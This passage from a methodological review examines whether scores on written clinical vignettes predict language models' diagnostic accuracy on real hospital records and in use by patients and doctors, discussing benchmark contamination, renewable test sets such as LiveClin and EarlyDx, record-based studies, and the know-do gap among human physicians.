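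Reusing the cases also risks exposing them. Physicians in the 2023 trial consulted ChatGPT Plus, so their conversations could have entered OpenAI's training data, as could those in which Rutledge typed unpublished cases. The o1-preview test carried less risk because it used OpenAI's API. A private set can end up in training data without anyone publishing it, and the researchers who own it might never find out.

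Secret cases also go out of date. The Berner cases are more than 30 years old, so none of the patients can have Covid-19.

### Larger private sets

*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) compared models in English and Polish on a private set of cases. The team wrote 40 vignettes from real patients, obtained 14 more from the Goh trial's researchers, and chose 30 of the 54. Six models answered each case in both languages, and physicians scored the answers out of 24 on a similar grid.

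GPT-5 averaged 19.2 points in both languages, while Qwen 2.5 averaged 6.7 points less in Polish than in English. Because the cases were unpublished, Qwen's gap is more likely to come from weaker reasoning in Polish than from having memorised the cases in English.

Thirty cases were enough to measure the total score fairly precisely. The 95% interval for GPT-5's difference between English and Polish was about 2 points either way, which excludes a gap as large as Qwen's. The results for final diagnoses were much less certain, because GPT-5 got 96.7% right in English and 89.7% in Polish, a difference of only about two cases.

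Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues ran every model except GPT-5 on computers they controlled, so those five tests did not send the cases to a model developer. This is the safest way to use a private set of cases, but it works only for models that outsiders can download, which excludes the strongest models of 2026. The team also acknowledges that withholding the vignettes makes the study harder for other researchers to reproduce.

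Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tried to combine secrecy with outside checking. They published four of their 32 real cases, most of which include an X-ray or scan, and withheld the other 28. They entered all 32 into seven public chat services, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and saved every conversation as a link so that anyone could replay it. But the links for the withheld cases also reveal those cases, so the team can't let outsiders check the grading of those 28 without giving up their secrecy.

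The systems passed only 5 to 8 of the 32 cases, and the difference between the best and the worst could easily be due to chance (P = 0.55). A surgeon chose each case because it contained something likely to mislead a model, and no physicians took the test for comparison, so the low scores don't show that models fail whenever they can't rely on memory. Sharma and colleagues also say they may offer evaluation on the withheld cases as a service, which would give them a financial interest in keeping those cases secret and difficult.

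### Replacing the cases twice a year

Secrecy matters less if researchers replace the cases before new models can learn them. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which every case is scheduled to be replaced each January and July. The first edition has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions, taken from case reports published in the first half of 2025. Each case has several ten-option multiple-choice questions that follow the patient from the first visit to later treatment.

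OpenAI's o3 wrote the questions. A second copy of o3 criticised them and sent them back for revision, and a third rejected any question set that contradicted the case report or that a test-taker could not solve. Of 2,092 sets, 1,869 passed. A team of 239 physicians then checked these against the same two criteria, with senior physicians reviewing their colleagues' work, and 1,822 passed. The researchers sampled the final 1,407 from these to cover 72 groups of diseases.

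The physicians also saw o3's assessments, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. But a smaller comparison on 200 case reports suggests that o3 was a competent author when another copy checked its work:

| Who wrote the questions | Passed physicians' check | Too easy | Cost per 100 case reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 92.5% | 38.5% | $4,534 |
| o3 alone | 84.5% | 16.5% | $35 |
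| o3 with a second copy as critic | 93.0% | 5.5% | $222 |

A question counted as too easy if three weaker models all answered it correctly. Of the questions that the third copy of o3 approved, 98.4% then passed the physicians' check. Wang and colleagues estimate that each new edition costs $53,500, of which $45,000 is for quality control.

Of the 26 models tested, o3 scored highest at 35.7%, followed by GPT-5 at 35.5%. These scores look low because a model had to answer every question about a case correctly to get credit for it. With 4.7 questions per case, a model that answered each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 35%. On a sample of 100 cases, the most senior physicians did better than any model, and o3 and GPT-5 did slightly better than the less senior physicians.

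Using o3 to make the test may also have raised its own score. A copy of o3 rejected any question set in which it found no logical path to an answer, which probably removed some questions that o3 would have got wrong. The effect can't have been overwhelming, since o3 still failed nearly two-thirds of the cases, but it could easily explain o3's 0.2-point lead over GPT-5.

To show why benchmarks need renewing, Wang and colleagues tested models on case reports from five half-year periods, with 200 cases from each. GPT-5's best score on cases from before its training cutoff was 45.0%, and it scored nearly 10 points lower on later cases. They attribute the drop to contamination and to medical knowledge that GPT-5 had not learned. However, the 95% interval for a difference between two sets of 200 cases is about 10 points either way, and the comparison uses GPT-5's best result on the older cases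 rather than its average. The later cases may also have been harder. The drop is consistent with memorisation but is weak evidence of how much memorisation contributed.

New cases can soon end up in training data. Wang and colleagues published their data, and even without it, training text from late 2025 could include the original case reports. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) describes a related difficulty with another set of recent reports: some developers do not disclose their training cutoffs, so nobody can guarantee that every case is new to every model.

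LiveClin's dependence on case reports also limits which patients it can include. Physicians classed 84% of its cases as rare conditions. GPT-5 did about equally well on the rare and common conditions, but journals usually publish a case of a common condition because something about it was unusual.

### Comparing one edition with the next

If the best score rises from 36% in January to 40% in July, the models may have improved or the new cases may be easier. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues run existing models again on each new edition. The difference between an old model's two scores shows how much the difficulty has changed. This works only while the old model is available, and companies withdraw models. Downloadable models are better for this purpose because researchers can keep an exact copy.

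A benchmark can also keep some of the same cases in every edition, as anchors. Suppose 100 secret anchor cases appear in both January and July. In January, model A solves 40% of the anchors and 40% of the other cases. In July, model B solves 50% of the anchors and 44% of the other cases. Model B is 10 points better on identical cases but only 4 points better on the rest, so July's new cases are about 6 points harder than January's.

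Even 100 anchors would give only a rough answer. If models A and B differed on 30 of them, the 95% interval for the 10-point lead would extend about 11 points either way. Several hundred anchors would be more precise, but every use could expose them, as with the Berner cases. If model B had memorised some of the anchors, it would seem better than it was, and the new cases would seem harder than they were.

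Wang and colleagues also check for contamination with two private sets of 140 cases each, from July and August 2025. They take the small changes in scores as a sign that the benchmark is sound, but the changes are oddly uniform. All nine models scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher on the July set than on the main set, and 1.2 to 1.4 points lower on the August set. With 140 cases, a score of 35% has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance should have moved the models by different amounts. The pattern needs an explanation before anyone relies on these figures.

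### Questions built from a guideline

Lundin and colleagues generate questions with a program instead of using a fixed set. The program uses a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, that a physician built by hand from the World Health Organization's guidelines on childhood illness. The graph has more than 300 links between more than 200 entries, including 31 conditions, 79 symptoms and 84 treatments. To make a question, the program picks a condition and follows a link, for example to its treatment. It then chooses one of four wordings, a random age within the condition's range, and three wrong options that suit a child of that age.

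The program can therefore produce a question that has never appeared anywhere, and when the guidelines change, only the graph needs updating. However, rewording a question doesn't stop a model from using medical facts it has already learned, and the questions are much simpler than vignettes. One question gives the diagnosis of a 21-month-old, "very severe disease", and asks which treatment is recommended.

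The physician who built the graph also reviewed all 432 questions in the first test, and no second clinician checked the work. Another reviewer might have caught a flaw in one of the published examples, a question about what a child with convulsions is most likely to have. The correct answer is "very severe disease", but one of the options marked wrong is "severe pneumonia or very severe disease", which is also true of any child with very severe disease. A mistake in one of the graph's links would affect every question built from that link.

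Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both scored 72%, and MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, scored 51%. No clinicians took the test, so it is hard to judge whether 72% is good. Lundin and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between wordings. On one wording of the question about when a child should return, the models scored between 14% and 57%. But the four wordings shared only 29 follow-up questions, about seven each, so much of that variation could be chance.

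### Patients built from triage records

*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes a way to generate whole patient cases from assessments by Germany's medical on-call service. People who contact the service answer a structured questionnaire by phone, online or in person, and software recommends how soon they should get care. The researchers sampled 50,000 of the 3.2 million assessments from one year and sorted them into groups with similar answers. They kept 514 groups, which covered 96.8% of the sample, and created one representative patient for each.

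To make each group's representative patient, the program started with the real assessment closest to the group's centre. It then tried changing the answers, first to bring the patient closer to the centre and then to add detail. About three-quarters of the resulting patients are artificial combinations of answers, and the rest are unchanged real assessments. GPT-4.1 turned the answers into prose. Each vignette is weighted by the size of its group, so researchers could estimate how many callers a model's mistake would affect.

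The team ran the representatives through the original triage software, and the recommended urgency usually agreed well with that of their groups (a rank correlation of 0.78). The vignettes therefore preserve the software's assessment of the patients, which may differ from a doctor's. Three of the researchers also compared 50 vignettes with the underlying answers. GPT-4.1 had invented one statement and misrepresented four, so up to one vignette in ten contained an invented or distorted detail. It had also left out 24 statements, 21 of them concerning the same preliminary question about immediate danger to life.

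The method also makes the patients too similar to one another. If 60% of the people in a group are women, its representative will probably be a woman, which leaves out the men. After weighting, 71% of the generated patients are female, compared with 57% of the sample. Children aged 9 to 13 fall from 2.2% to 0.2%, and cases that can wait more than 24 hours fall from 14.0% to 7.7%. This loss of variety came from reducing each group to one typical patient, not from GPT-4.1.

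An early review by medical experts found contradictory timelines and missing details, such as how an accident had happened. The team plans to have physicians correct every vignette and to have five medical experts agree on the triage answers. Until then, the set has no clinician-approved answer key. The researchers also hope to publish the set, and models could then memorise it like any other fixed set. They could make another from a later year's records, but physicians would have to review that one too.

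### The editing that remains

Even when cases are new or secret, someone has already selected them or the information they contain. Goh and colleagues point out that clinicians had selected and summarised the findings in their vignettes, so the test did not cover interviewing a patient or collecting data. In the German records, the questions had already been set by the questionnaire. In the ClinEdge cases, the model usually has to read the scan itself, but a surgeon chose the cases because there was something to find.

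Replacing "livedo reticularis" with "a purple, red, lacy rash" makes a case harder, but the description still reveals that the patient has a rash and that it may matter. In the patient's hospital record, the rash might appear only once, in a nurse's note from the second night, or not at all.

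## Do vignette scores predict accuracy on real patient records?

Some models now do well even on hospital records, which contain a lot of irrelevant detail. In a 2026 comparison, OpenAI's o1 correctly diagnosed emergency patients from their records more often than two experienced doctors did, and earlier tests on written cases had similar results. But few researchers have scored the same models on both vignettes and records, and the little evidence available doesn't show that the model with the better vignette score will be more accurate on records.

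### What prediction would look like

To find out whether vignette scores predict accuracy on records, researchers have to test the same models on both, preferably with patients who have similar problems. They can then report how closely the two sets of scores move together (the correlation), how far accuracy falls, and whether the models finish in the same order. These measures can disagree, as three invented models show at two invented hospitals:

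| | Vignettes | Records, hospital X | Records, hospital Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 72% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| Model C | 70% | 50% | 75% |

At hospital X, every model scores 20 points lower on patient records than on vignettes, but the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so subtracting 20 from a model's vignette score gives its exact score on records. At hospital Y, the average drop is only 5 points, but the correlation is −0.5 and the model that scores best on vignettes scores worst on records.

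Correlation also depends on how different the models are. Suppose that in a varied group of models, vignette accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy on records. Now keep only the leading models, whose vignette accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points. If *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the new spread divided by the old one, the correlation in the smaller group is about

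*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.2, the correlation is 0.26. The vignettes are as good a test as before, but accuracy on records also depends on other abilities, such as handling long or contradictory notes. When models barely differ on vignettes, those other abilities mostly determine how they rank on records.

Sampling error weakens the correlation further. On 45 vignettes, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is more than the real spread among these models. If the errors were independent, the measured correlation would be about 0.14. The 21 models that Rao and colleagues tested on the MSD Manual cases all scored between 0.81 and 0.90, so even a good test might have been a poor guide to how they would rank on real patient records.

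Including older models raises the correlation between vignette scores and accuracy on real records. Models from GPT-3.5 to late 2026 would probably show a high correlation between almost any two medical tests, because models have improved at nearly everything. That correlation wouldn't help a hospital choose between two current models.

### How often researchers use real patient data

*A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues; final version in *JAMA*, 2025) found that studies of language models in healthcare rarely used data from real patient care. According to OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*, only 5% of the 519 studies did. Almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing-exam questions, and 19.5% focused on diagnosis. The review covered studies published between January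 2022 and February 2024, so it misses most of the record-based tests below.

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. They found that 60% used public benchmarks based on exams and 40% used hospital data. Highly cited papers may be more ambitious than the average study.

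Privacy is one reason for the shortage. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals test the benchmarks themselves, without sharing patient records. Each hospital would run models on a public benchmark and on its own patient records, then publish only how well the benchmark scores predicted performance on the records.

### The same models on exam questions and patients

Alaa and colleagues tested seven models on MedQA questions and matching doctors' notes at one large academic medical centre. They chose questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and matched each to ten notes written by doctors that mentioned the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". The last column below is an estimate from the other three, assuming that every question had the same number of notes.

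| Model | Exam questions | Hospital notes | Notes for questions it got right | Notes for questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

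Accuracy was on average 25 points lower on the notes than on the exam, but the drop was only 6 points for Llama 3 and 43 for GPT-4. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two scores modest, but their figures give −0.06, which is practically zero. The models' exam scores were well spread out, so a narrow range of scores doesn't explain the weak correlation. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to 0.18. With only seven models, the 95% interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.78 to +0.73, so the study can't rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

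The exam questions were better at predicting which topics a model would handle well. JSL MedLlama was right on about 49% of the notes matched to questions it had answered correctly, and on about 18% of those matched to questions it had missed. The difference was at least 17 percentage points for five of the seven models. Alaa and colleagues saw little predictive value because they compared the 49% with the model's overall accuracy of 37%, which includes the same notes. Some topics are probably easy in both forms, which would produce part of this pattern whatever a model had learned.

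The exam questions were only loosely matched to the patient notes, so a patient whose plan mentions a drug may have little in common with the patient in the question. The exam also offered answer choices, which the notes did not. Adding more choices to the exam questions lowered every model's score, so part of the 25-point drop comes from the answer format.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also gave models both exam questions and real cases in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*. Their Bones and Joints benchmark has 1,245 questions, of which 230 come from Chinese qualifying exams. The other 1,015 cover 203 patients from eight hospitals, with five questions about each patient. In September 2026, news coverage of a later version published in *npj Digital Medicine* mistakenly described all 1,245 questions as patient cases.

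The models scored above 90% on the multiple-choice exam questions and below 60% on the open-ended patient questions. The patient questions differed in three ways: they had no answer choices, they required the models to read X-rays and scans, and they came from real cases. The images probably account for much of the drop. When the models had to pick one of five diagnoses from an image alone, they scored between 20% and 40%, and guessing would give 20%.

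Models that accept only text received the radiologist's report instead of the scan. MedGPT, a medical model, got 83.3% of these diagnoses right, and DeepSeek-R1 got 70.0%. MedGPT had scored about 13 points higher (96.0%) on the exam's clinical notes, probably partly because the exam gave it answers to choose from. Text vignettes also describe the scan findings, so a high score on them doesn't measure whether a model can read the scan.

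These were models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues call the cases "textbook-like" because the symptoms and findings mostly agreed with one another. Less carefully chosen records might have lowered the scores further.

### Abdominal pain, from Llama 2 to 2026

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) reported an early large test on real patient records in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. They used MIMIC, a database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and selected 2,400 patients who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain. All turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel).

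MIMIC's rules at the time barred researchers from sending the data to outside companies, so Hager and colleagues couldn't test GPT-4. They instead tested Llama 2 Chat and four related models, which they could run on their own computers. This probably made records look harder than they were in some early comparisons, which set the strongest models' scores on vignettes against weaker models' scores on records.

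On 80 of the patients, with all the relevant findings supplied, four hospital doctors averaged 89%. The best model scored 73%, and the weakest was 25 points behind the doctors. On all 2,400 patients, the three models that could follow the instructions for requesting tests did worse when they had to gather the findings themselves. OASST, the best of the three, fell from 67.8% to 54.9%, a drop of 13 points. *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine*, a summary by one of the researchers, compares the 54.9% with the 73%. That 18-point gap overstates the drop because the two figures come from different groups of patients.

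The models had other weaknesses that a short vignette might not have revealed, because a vignette presents its findings in one fixed order and usually leaves out most of the normal results. Changing the order of the same findings changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Its accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 18.5 points when it received only the history and the radiology reports, without the examination and laboratory results. When Hager and colleagues gave it laboratory results together with the normal range, it classified only 26.5% of the low results as low. Earlier studies had found that Llama 2 and the two medical models in the test could match or beat ChatGPT on medical exams, so these problems would have been hard to predict from exam scores.

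*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DxEvolve, a system built around newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, that has caught up with the doctors on this test. With the strongest models, it reached 90.4% accuracy on the 80 patients, compared with the doctors' 88.8%. The difference is only about one patient, but DxEvolve had to request each finding, while the doctors had seen them all at once.

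DxEvolve had also worked through practice cases. After each one, it wrote a note on the pattern of symptoms, the useful tests and any mistake it had made, and it could look up these notes later. The practice patients were not the ones it was tested on, but they came from the same hospital and had the same four diseases. On 400 MIMIC test patients, DxEvolve scored 11.2 points higher on average than the same models using Hager's original procedure, and the notes accounted for 9.1 of those points.

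The notes helped less at the Chinese PLA General Hospital, where they added 5 points for diseases DxEvolve had practised on and 4.5 points for two it had not. Roughly half the benefit in Boston may therefore have come from familiarity with that hospital's records. A doctor who had just worked through up to 2,000 similar cases with the answers would probably also improve, so the 90.4% isn't a fair measure of how well a model can do with unfamiliar records.

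### From published cases to an emergency department

The most direct evidence that success on written cases carries over to patients comes from an April 2026 *Science* paper by Brodeur and colleagues. They first tested o1-preview on several sets of written cases. The NEJM Healer row below covers teaching cases, for which graders scored how well each answer presented its reasoning.

| Written cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
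|---|---|---|---|
| 70 CPCs, exact or very close diagnosis | 88.6% | 72.9% | Not tested |
| NEJM Healer, answers with full marks | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| Grey Matters, median score | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Six Berner cases, median score | 97% | 92% | 74% |

o1-preview also chose the right next test in 87.5% of 136 CPCs. It had no clear advantage on two other tasks. Its lists of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss were not significantly better than those of GPT-4 or physicians, and it was only slightly better than GPT-4 at estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test.

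Brodeur and colleagues then used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. GPT-4o, the full version of o1, and two attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) received the text available at three stages: when a nurse first assessed the patient, when an emergency doctor did, and when the hospital admitted the patient to a ward or intensive care. Each could list up to five diagnoses. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing their source, and the table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

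| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 scored higher than both doctors at every stage, and it also did better than GPT-4o overall. Its lead was larger at the first two stages, when there was less to go on, than at admission. At the nurse's assessment, o1 was right about 9 more patients than one doctor and 13 more than the other. By admission, it was ahead of the better doctor by only two patients, and the differences at that stage were not statistically significant.

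Scores on the written cases therefore correctly predicted whether the model or the physicians would do better, but they seem to have overstated the gap. o1-preview led physicians by 23 points on the Berner cases and 55 on Grey Matters, while o1's lead in the emergency department was between 3 and 20 points. The scoring differed, so these gaps aren't strictly comparable. But MAI-DxO's lead over physicians also shrank between the CPCs and the hospital records in SDBench.

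The gap between o1-preview's 88.6% on the CPCs and o1's 67.1% on real patients can't be attributed to the use of real patients alone, because the models and tests also differed. o1 is a later version of the model. CPCs are unusually difficult cases, which should lower scores, but they come with a full account of the patient's history and tests, which should raise them. The nurse's note has very little of that information. o1-preview could list any number of diagnoses for a CPC, while o1 was limited to five. o1-preview may also have seen some of the CPCs in training, although the comparison across its training cutoff was inconclusive.

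The admission stage is a closer match because by then the record contains most of the early test results. The 7-point gap between 88.6% and 81.6% has a 95% interval from about −4 to +18, so these results are compatible with either a large loss of accuracy on real records or no loss.

Random selection makes this sample much more representative than a set of vignettes, but it includes only 76 patients from one hospital. The two doctors specialised in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine, and they read about the patients instead of seeing them as they normally would. The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. Hiding who wrote each list worked, since in 84% of cases one grader couldn't tell whether it was a person or a model, and in 94% the other couldn't. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment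 immediately and who can go home, which this test didn't measure.

### EarlyDx

EarlyDx, the July 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, is far larger, with 154,834 emergency visits from MIMIC that all led to hospital admission. The model receives what was in the record at the time of admission and has to list the patient's diagnoses in its own words. Almost all records include the chief complaint and first vital signs, but only 65% include a radiology report and only 16% include new laboratory results.

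The reference answers are the diagnoses that the hospital billed for the emergency visit. Li and colleagues had a language model check each one against the record. The model classified 32.7% as directly supported by the evidence at admission, 37.0% as indirectly supported, and 30.4% as unsupported. The main score uses only the directly supported diagnoses. Without this check, nearly a third of the reference answers would have been diagnoses that nobody could have worked out from the material supplied.

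The table gives recall (the share of those diagnoses that each list included), precision (the share of each list's suggestions that matched one of those diagnoses), and F1, which combines the two and is low if either is low.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 27% | 0.40 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69% | 26% | 0.37 |
| MedGemma-4B | 40% | 26% | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% | 17% | 0.28 |
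| Nemotron-550B | 54% | 16% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on EarlyDx | 54% | 48% | 0.51 |
| A clinician, on 1,000 visits | 68% | 20% | 0.31 |

An F1 of 0.40 is far below a vignette score of 90%, but the clinician scored only 0.31. The billing record has about 1.4 diagnoses per visit, while the clinician listed 2.6 on average and Claude Opus 4.8 listed 5.8. Many of their suggestions were therefore bound to count as wrong, including conditions that a doctor is right to consider but then rules out, such as a heart attack, because these don't appear on the bill.

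The models' ranking depends on how many diagnoses they list. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recall but one of the lowest F1 scores. After Li and colleagues showed it five examples with short lists, its F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.40, level with GPT-5.5. The small Qwen model led on F1 largely because it had been trained to give about as many diagnoses as the hospital billed. If a vignette benchmark had ranked Claude above GPT-5.5, the EarlyDx results could support or contradict that ranking, depending on the metric and the prompt.

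For six dangerous conditions, including pulmonary embolism, heart attack and sepsis, the clinician found 78% of the recorded cases, and 44% of the clinician's warnings were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 found 85% of the cases, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. In a sample of 200 visits, it warned of these conditions in 46, while the hospital had recorded them in 14. The trained Qwen model found only 54% of the cases, but 78% of its warnings were correct. Some of these figures come from small samples, but they show a trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms that a single accuracy score would not show.

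Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly copy diagnoses that the record already states. Models without special training found 37% to 65% of the stated diagnoses but only 3% to 31% of those they had to infer, while the clinician did about equally well on both. The contrast may be real, but its size is uncertain because these figures conflict with the main results. There, GPT-5.5 found 77% of all the diagnoses, which is impossible if it found at most 65% of either kind.

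GLM-5.2's F1 also fell with patient age, from 0.48 for patients aged 18 to 40 to 0.30 for those over 75, and the three other systems in that comparison declined too. Older patients have more diagnoses per visit, which makes a complete match harder. Vignettes that leave out long-term illnesses and medicines, as El-Osta's 139 cases did, also represent older patients worst.

### Clinicians' reasoning in the record

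Like vignettes, patient records can contain hints about the diagnosis, because clinicians write them after they have begun to work out what is wrong. If the woman with the pulmonary embolism were in MIMIC, her record might show that a doctor had ordered a CT scan of her lung arteries. Doctors order that scan mainly when they suspect a clot, so the order would be a strong hint even without the result.

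Some patient records already contain the diagnosis. In the example Li and colleagues print, a 60-year-old man has a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Another hospital had already found it, so his chief complaint reads "SAH, Transfer", where SAH is the standard abbreviation for his diagnosis. The report on his CT scan then gives the full name.

Hager and colleagues tried to remove such clues by excluding patients whose history named the disease, blanking out later mentions of it, and keeping the radiologists' descriptions but not their conclusions. Even so, 83% of the radiology reports on appendicitis described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. The histories and examinations also came from discharge summaries, whose writers knew the diagnosis and could leave out details that had proved irrelevant. In this respect, the 2,400 cases are more like vignettes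 than readers might expect from the phrase "real patient data".

Because of this problem, o1's results at the nurse's assessment are more informative than its higher scores later. The record at that stage contains the least reasoning by other people, and o1 still led the two doctors by about 12 and 17 points. By admission, colleagues had already examined the patient and chosen the tests, and both o1 and the two doctors could follow their thinking.

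The recorded diagnosis can also be wrong, and such errors can favour doctors over a model. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a wrong diagnosis in their record. A model correctly diagnoses 72 of the other 90 patients and 8 of these 10. It is right about 80 patients but scores 72%, because its correct diagnoses for those 8 don't match the record. A doctor also gets 72 of the 90 right, but makes the same mistake as the record for 8 of the 10 and is right about the other two. The doctor is right about 74 patients but scores 80%. If the model had learned the usual mistakes from similar records, the errors could favour the model instead.

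Surgery can provide better reference answers. Sharma and colleagues based ClinEdge's answers on what happened to each patient, including what surgeons found. In Hager's data, 808 of the 957 patients with appendicitis had their appendix removed, so a surgeon saw it directly. But surgeons operate only when doctors already strongly suspect a diagnosis, and a patient whose appendicitis nobody suspected would not be among the 957.

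## Do vignette scores predict results when doctors and patients use the model?

A model that diagnoses from a hospital record still does so without a user. In ordinary use, people have to describe the patient to the model and decide what to do with its answer. Long before language models existed, researchers studied a similar problem in human doctors by comparing their answers to vignettes with the care they gave.

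### Vignettes and unannounced actors

Comparing doctors on their own patients is difficult because no two doctors see the same ones. Researchers can instead train actors, known as standardised patients, to visit different doctors with the same scripted illness. The doctor doesn't know which patient is the actor. After the visit, the actor records what the doctor asked, examined, ordered and prescribed.

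*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) reports a 1997 trial at two US Veterans Affairs medical centres. The trial compared how 20 physicians cared for actors posing as patients with how they answered vignettes of the same eight cases. The researchers scored the actors' reports, the vignette answers and the physicians' notes against the same criteria for good care. The physicians met 76.2% of the criteria with the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% according to their notes. In a larger study of 116 physicians at four sites, which used computerised vignettes, the scores were 73%, 68% and 63%, in the same order, according to the University of California, San Francisco news release *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004).

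In both studies, vignette scores were about 5 points below the scores with actors. This is good evidence that vignettes can estimate the average quality of care in a group of doctors, but weaker evidence about individual doctors. If one doctor scores 60% on vignettes and 80% with actors, and another scores 80% on vignettes and 60% with actors, the averages match but the vignettes rank the two doctors in the wrong order.

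Studies that matched individual doctors' scores found a much weaker relationship. In *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991), 36 Dutch general practitioners saw actors playing patients with four different cases during normal surgery hours. They later saw the same cases in a test, where the researchers asked them to do their best. The doctors averaged 81.8 in the test and 54.7 in practice, and the correlation between the two scores was −0.04, with a 95% interval from about −0.36 to +0.29. The correlation rose to 0.45 when the researchers took account of efficiency and consultation time. The test also used actors, so written cases can't explain the difference, and the doctors evidently worked differently when they knew they were being tested.

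A Chinese pilot study, *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, compared unannounced actors posing as patients with computer-simulated patients. The same providers saw both, at least a week apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between their scores in the two settings was 0.37 for taking a history, 0.27 for the physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests.

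### The gap between knowing and doing

Doctors may also know the right treatment and not give it. Das and Hammer (2005), in *Money for nothing*, gave vignettes to doctors in Delhi and observed the same doctors at work a month later. The doctors did less for patients than their vignette answers showed they knew how to do. The gap was smaller among private doctors, whom patients paid for each visit, than among public doctors on fixed salaries. Under-qualified private doctors scored lower on the vignettes than the better-qualified public doctors but gave better care on average.

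*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) studied 340 health practitioners in rural Bihar, India, 80% of whom had no medical degree. In the vignette on diarrhoea, a father asks for help for his two-year-old son. Actors later played the same father in the practitioners' clinics. The correct treatment is oral rehydration salts, which prevent dehydration. The share of practitioners who offered potentially harmful treatments rose from 20.9% in the vignette to 71.9% in the clinics.

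The 20.9% counts only practitioners who prescribed such drugs without rehydration salts or zinc. Another 68.8% prescribed the salts together with other unnecessary treatments. Much of the gap between the vignette and clinic results may therefore come from practitioners who mentioned the salts in an interview but left them out in the clinic. The gap also varied by disease. For pneumonia, 8.8% gave the correct treatment in the vignette and 13.0% gave it to the actors.

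*Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) summarises studies that gave providers a vignette some weeks after an actor had visited them with the same symptoms. Providers recommended appropriate tests more often in the vignette than with the actor, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi.

### Why this evidence does not transfer to models

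The vignettes in these studies were often closer to consultations than most model benchmarks are. In the San Francisco study, physicians worked on a computer in the normal order of a visit and were scored on taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests, diagnosing and choosing a treatment. In Bihar, one interviewer read out the father's scripted answers to the practitioner's questions while another wrote the questions down. These studies therefore do not validate a test that supplies every finding and marks only the diagnosis.

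Also, the doctor who answers a vignette later treats the patient. A doctor who thinks to ask about a recent flight when answering a vignette can also ask about it in the clinic, understand a rambling answer and order the scan. A model may have some of these skills without the others. On KlinikeBench, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro raised most of the topics that clinicians considered essential but rarely completed the required tool steps.

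The gap between tests and practice also has different causes for models than for doctors. A model doesn't get tired or lose income when it asks another question, so it may avoid some of the problems seen in Delhi. But how much it helps in practice depends on what people choose to type and whether they follow its advice, and neither affects its score when a researcher pastes in a complete case.

### When patients use the model

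In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much those two steps matter. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to imagine having the symptoms in up to two of ten written scenarios. The conditions behind the scenarios included pulmonary embolism, gallstones and the common cold. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

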